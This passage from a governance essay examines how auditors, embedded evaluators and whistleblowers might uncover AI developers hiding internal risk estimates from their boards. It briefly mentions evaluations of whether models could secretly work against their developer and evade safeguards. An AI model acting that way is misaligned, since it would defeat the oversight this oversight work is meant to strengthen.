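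Internal auditors can trace a figure from the original analysis to the board paper and note where it changed. They have access to the documents, and they can see that somebody replaced 1% with 0.1% without having to judge whether 1% is right. But internal audit can itself be inadequate. The OCC listed this among the failings it found in trading by JPMorgan's investment office, along with poor control over valuation and models. Auditors may also lack the expertise to challenge specialists, and they can check only the assessments they know about.

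An outside auditor depends less on the company's managers, but the company usually pays for the audit. The White House accord promises an outside auditor, and some states are adding audits required by law. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. Many evaluators also test models rather than examine what the company knows. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said it is very difficult to ensure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

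Testing can miss a withheld estimate because the auditor may get a different system from the one that worries the staff. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that published evaluations may not have represented how companies used their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said developers often run models internally with key safeguards off. An auditor could test the public version, agree that the risk is very low and never learn that staff had a much higher estimate for the internal one.

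### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer, who can follow training, read internal records and talk to employees. They might hear about an estimate that never reached a report. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that condition, although it may do careful work, and its size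 makes it less dependent on a single client than a small nonprofit. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled. It was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the internal resources its assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that access limited to each project falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still extend them.

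Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

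Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose six researchers tell Apollo that they put the yearly risk from an internal model at 2%, but the figure in the board paper is 0.1%. If none of them had written the 2% down, Apollo would probably need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing and could infer something from OpenAI's silence, but they couldn't assume the worst, because OpenAI might be protecting a trade secret.

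None of the four claims Apollo will assess is about what executives tell the board. Apollo could form its own view of the danger, and directors could compare that with management's, but it would discover a withheld staff estimate only by asking for one. The OCC's examiners, who were also stationed inside the company they supervised, missed JPMorgan's growing losses partly because they accepted the bank's reports. An embedded evaluator needs permission to ask staff for their estimates and a direct way to pass the answers to the directors. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of an October CNBC report, lists the reporting structure among the questions the companies' pledges left open.

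### Whistleblowers

An employee who has seen both the original estimate and the board paper can reveal the difference without waiting for an audit. Some will speak up only if they are prepared to lose their jobs, and some will be wrong about what the executive knew or told the directors in person.

The recipient also has to act on the tip. The SEC can pay people whose information leads to a successful case, and 12 people claimed an award for the JPMorgan case. Ten did not contest an initial refusal, and the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2016) rejected the other two claims. The SEC had marked those two claimants' tips for "no further action", and the investigators never received them. The order doesn't describe the tips, which may have been vague or had little to do with the losses.

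A tip about a risk estimate would be even easier to dismiss, because no money has gone missing and nobody has been hurt. If the employee can name the assessment, its date and the people who wrote it, the European AI Office could use its powers under the AI Act to demand that document.
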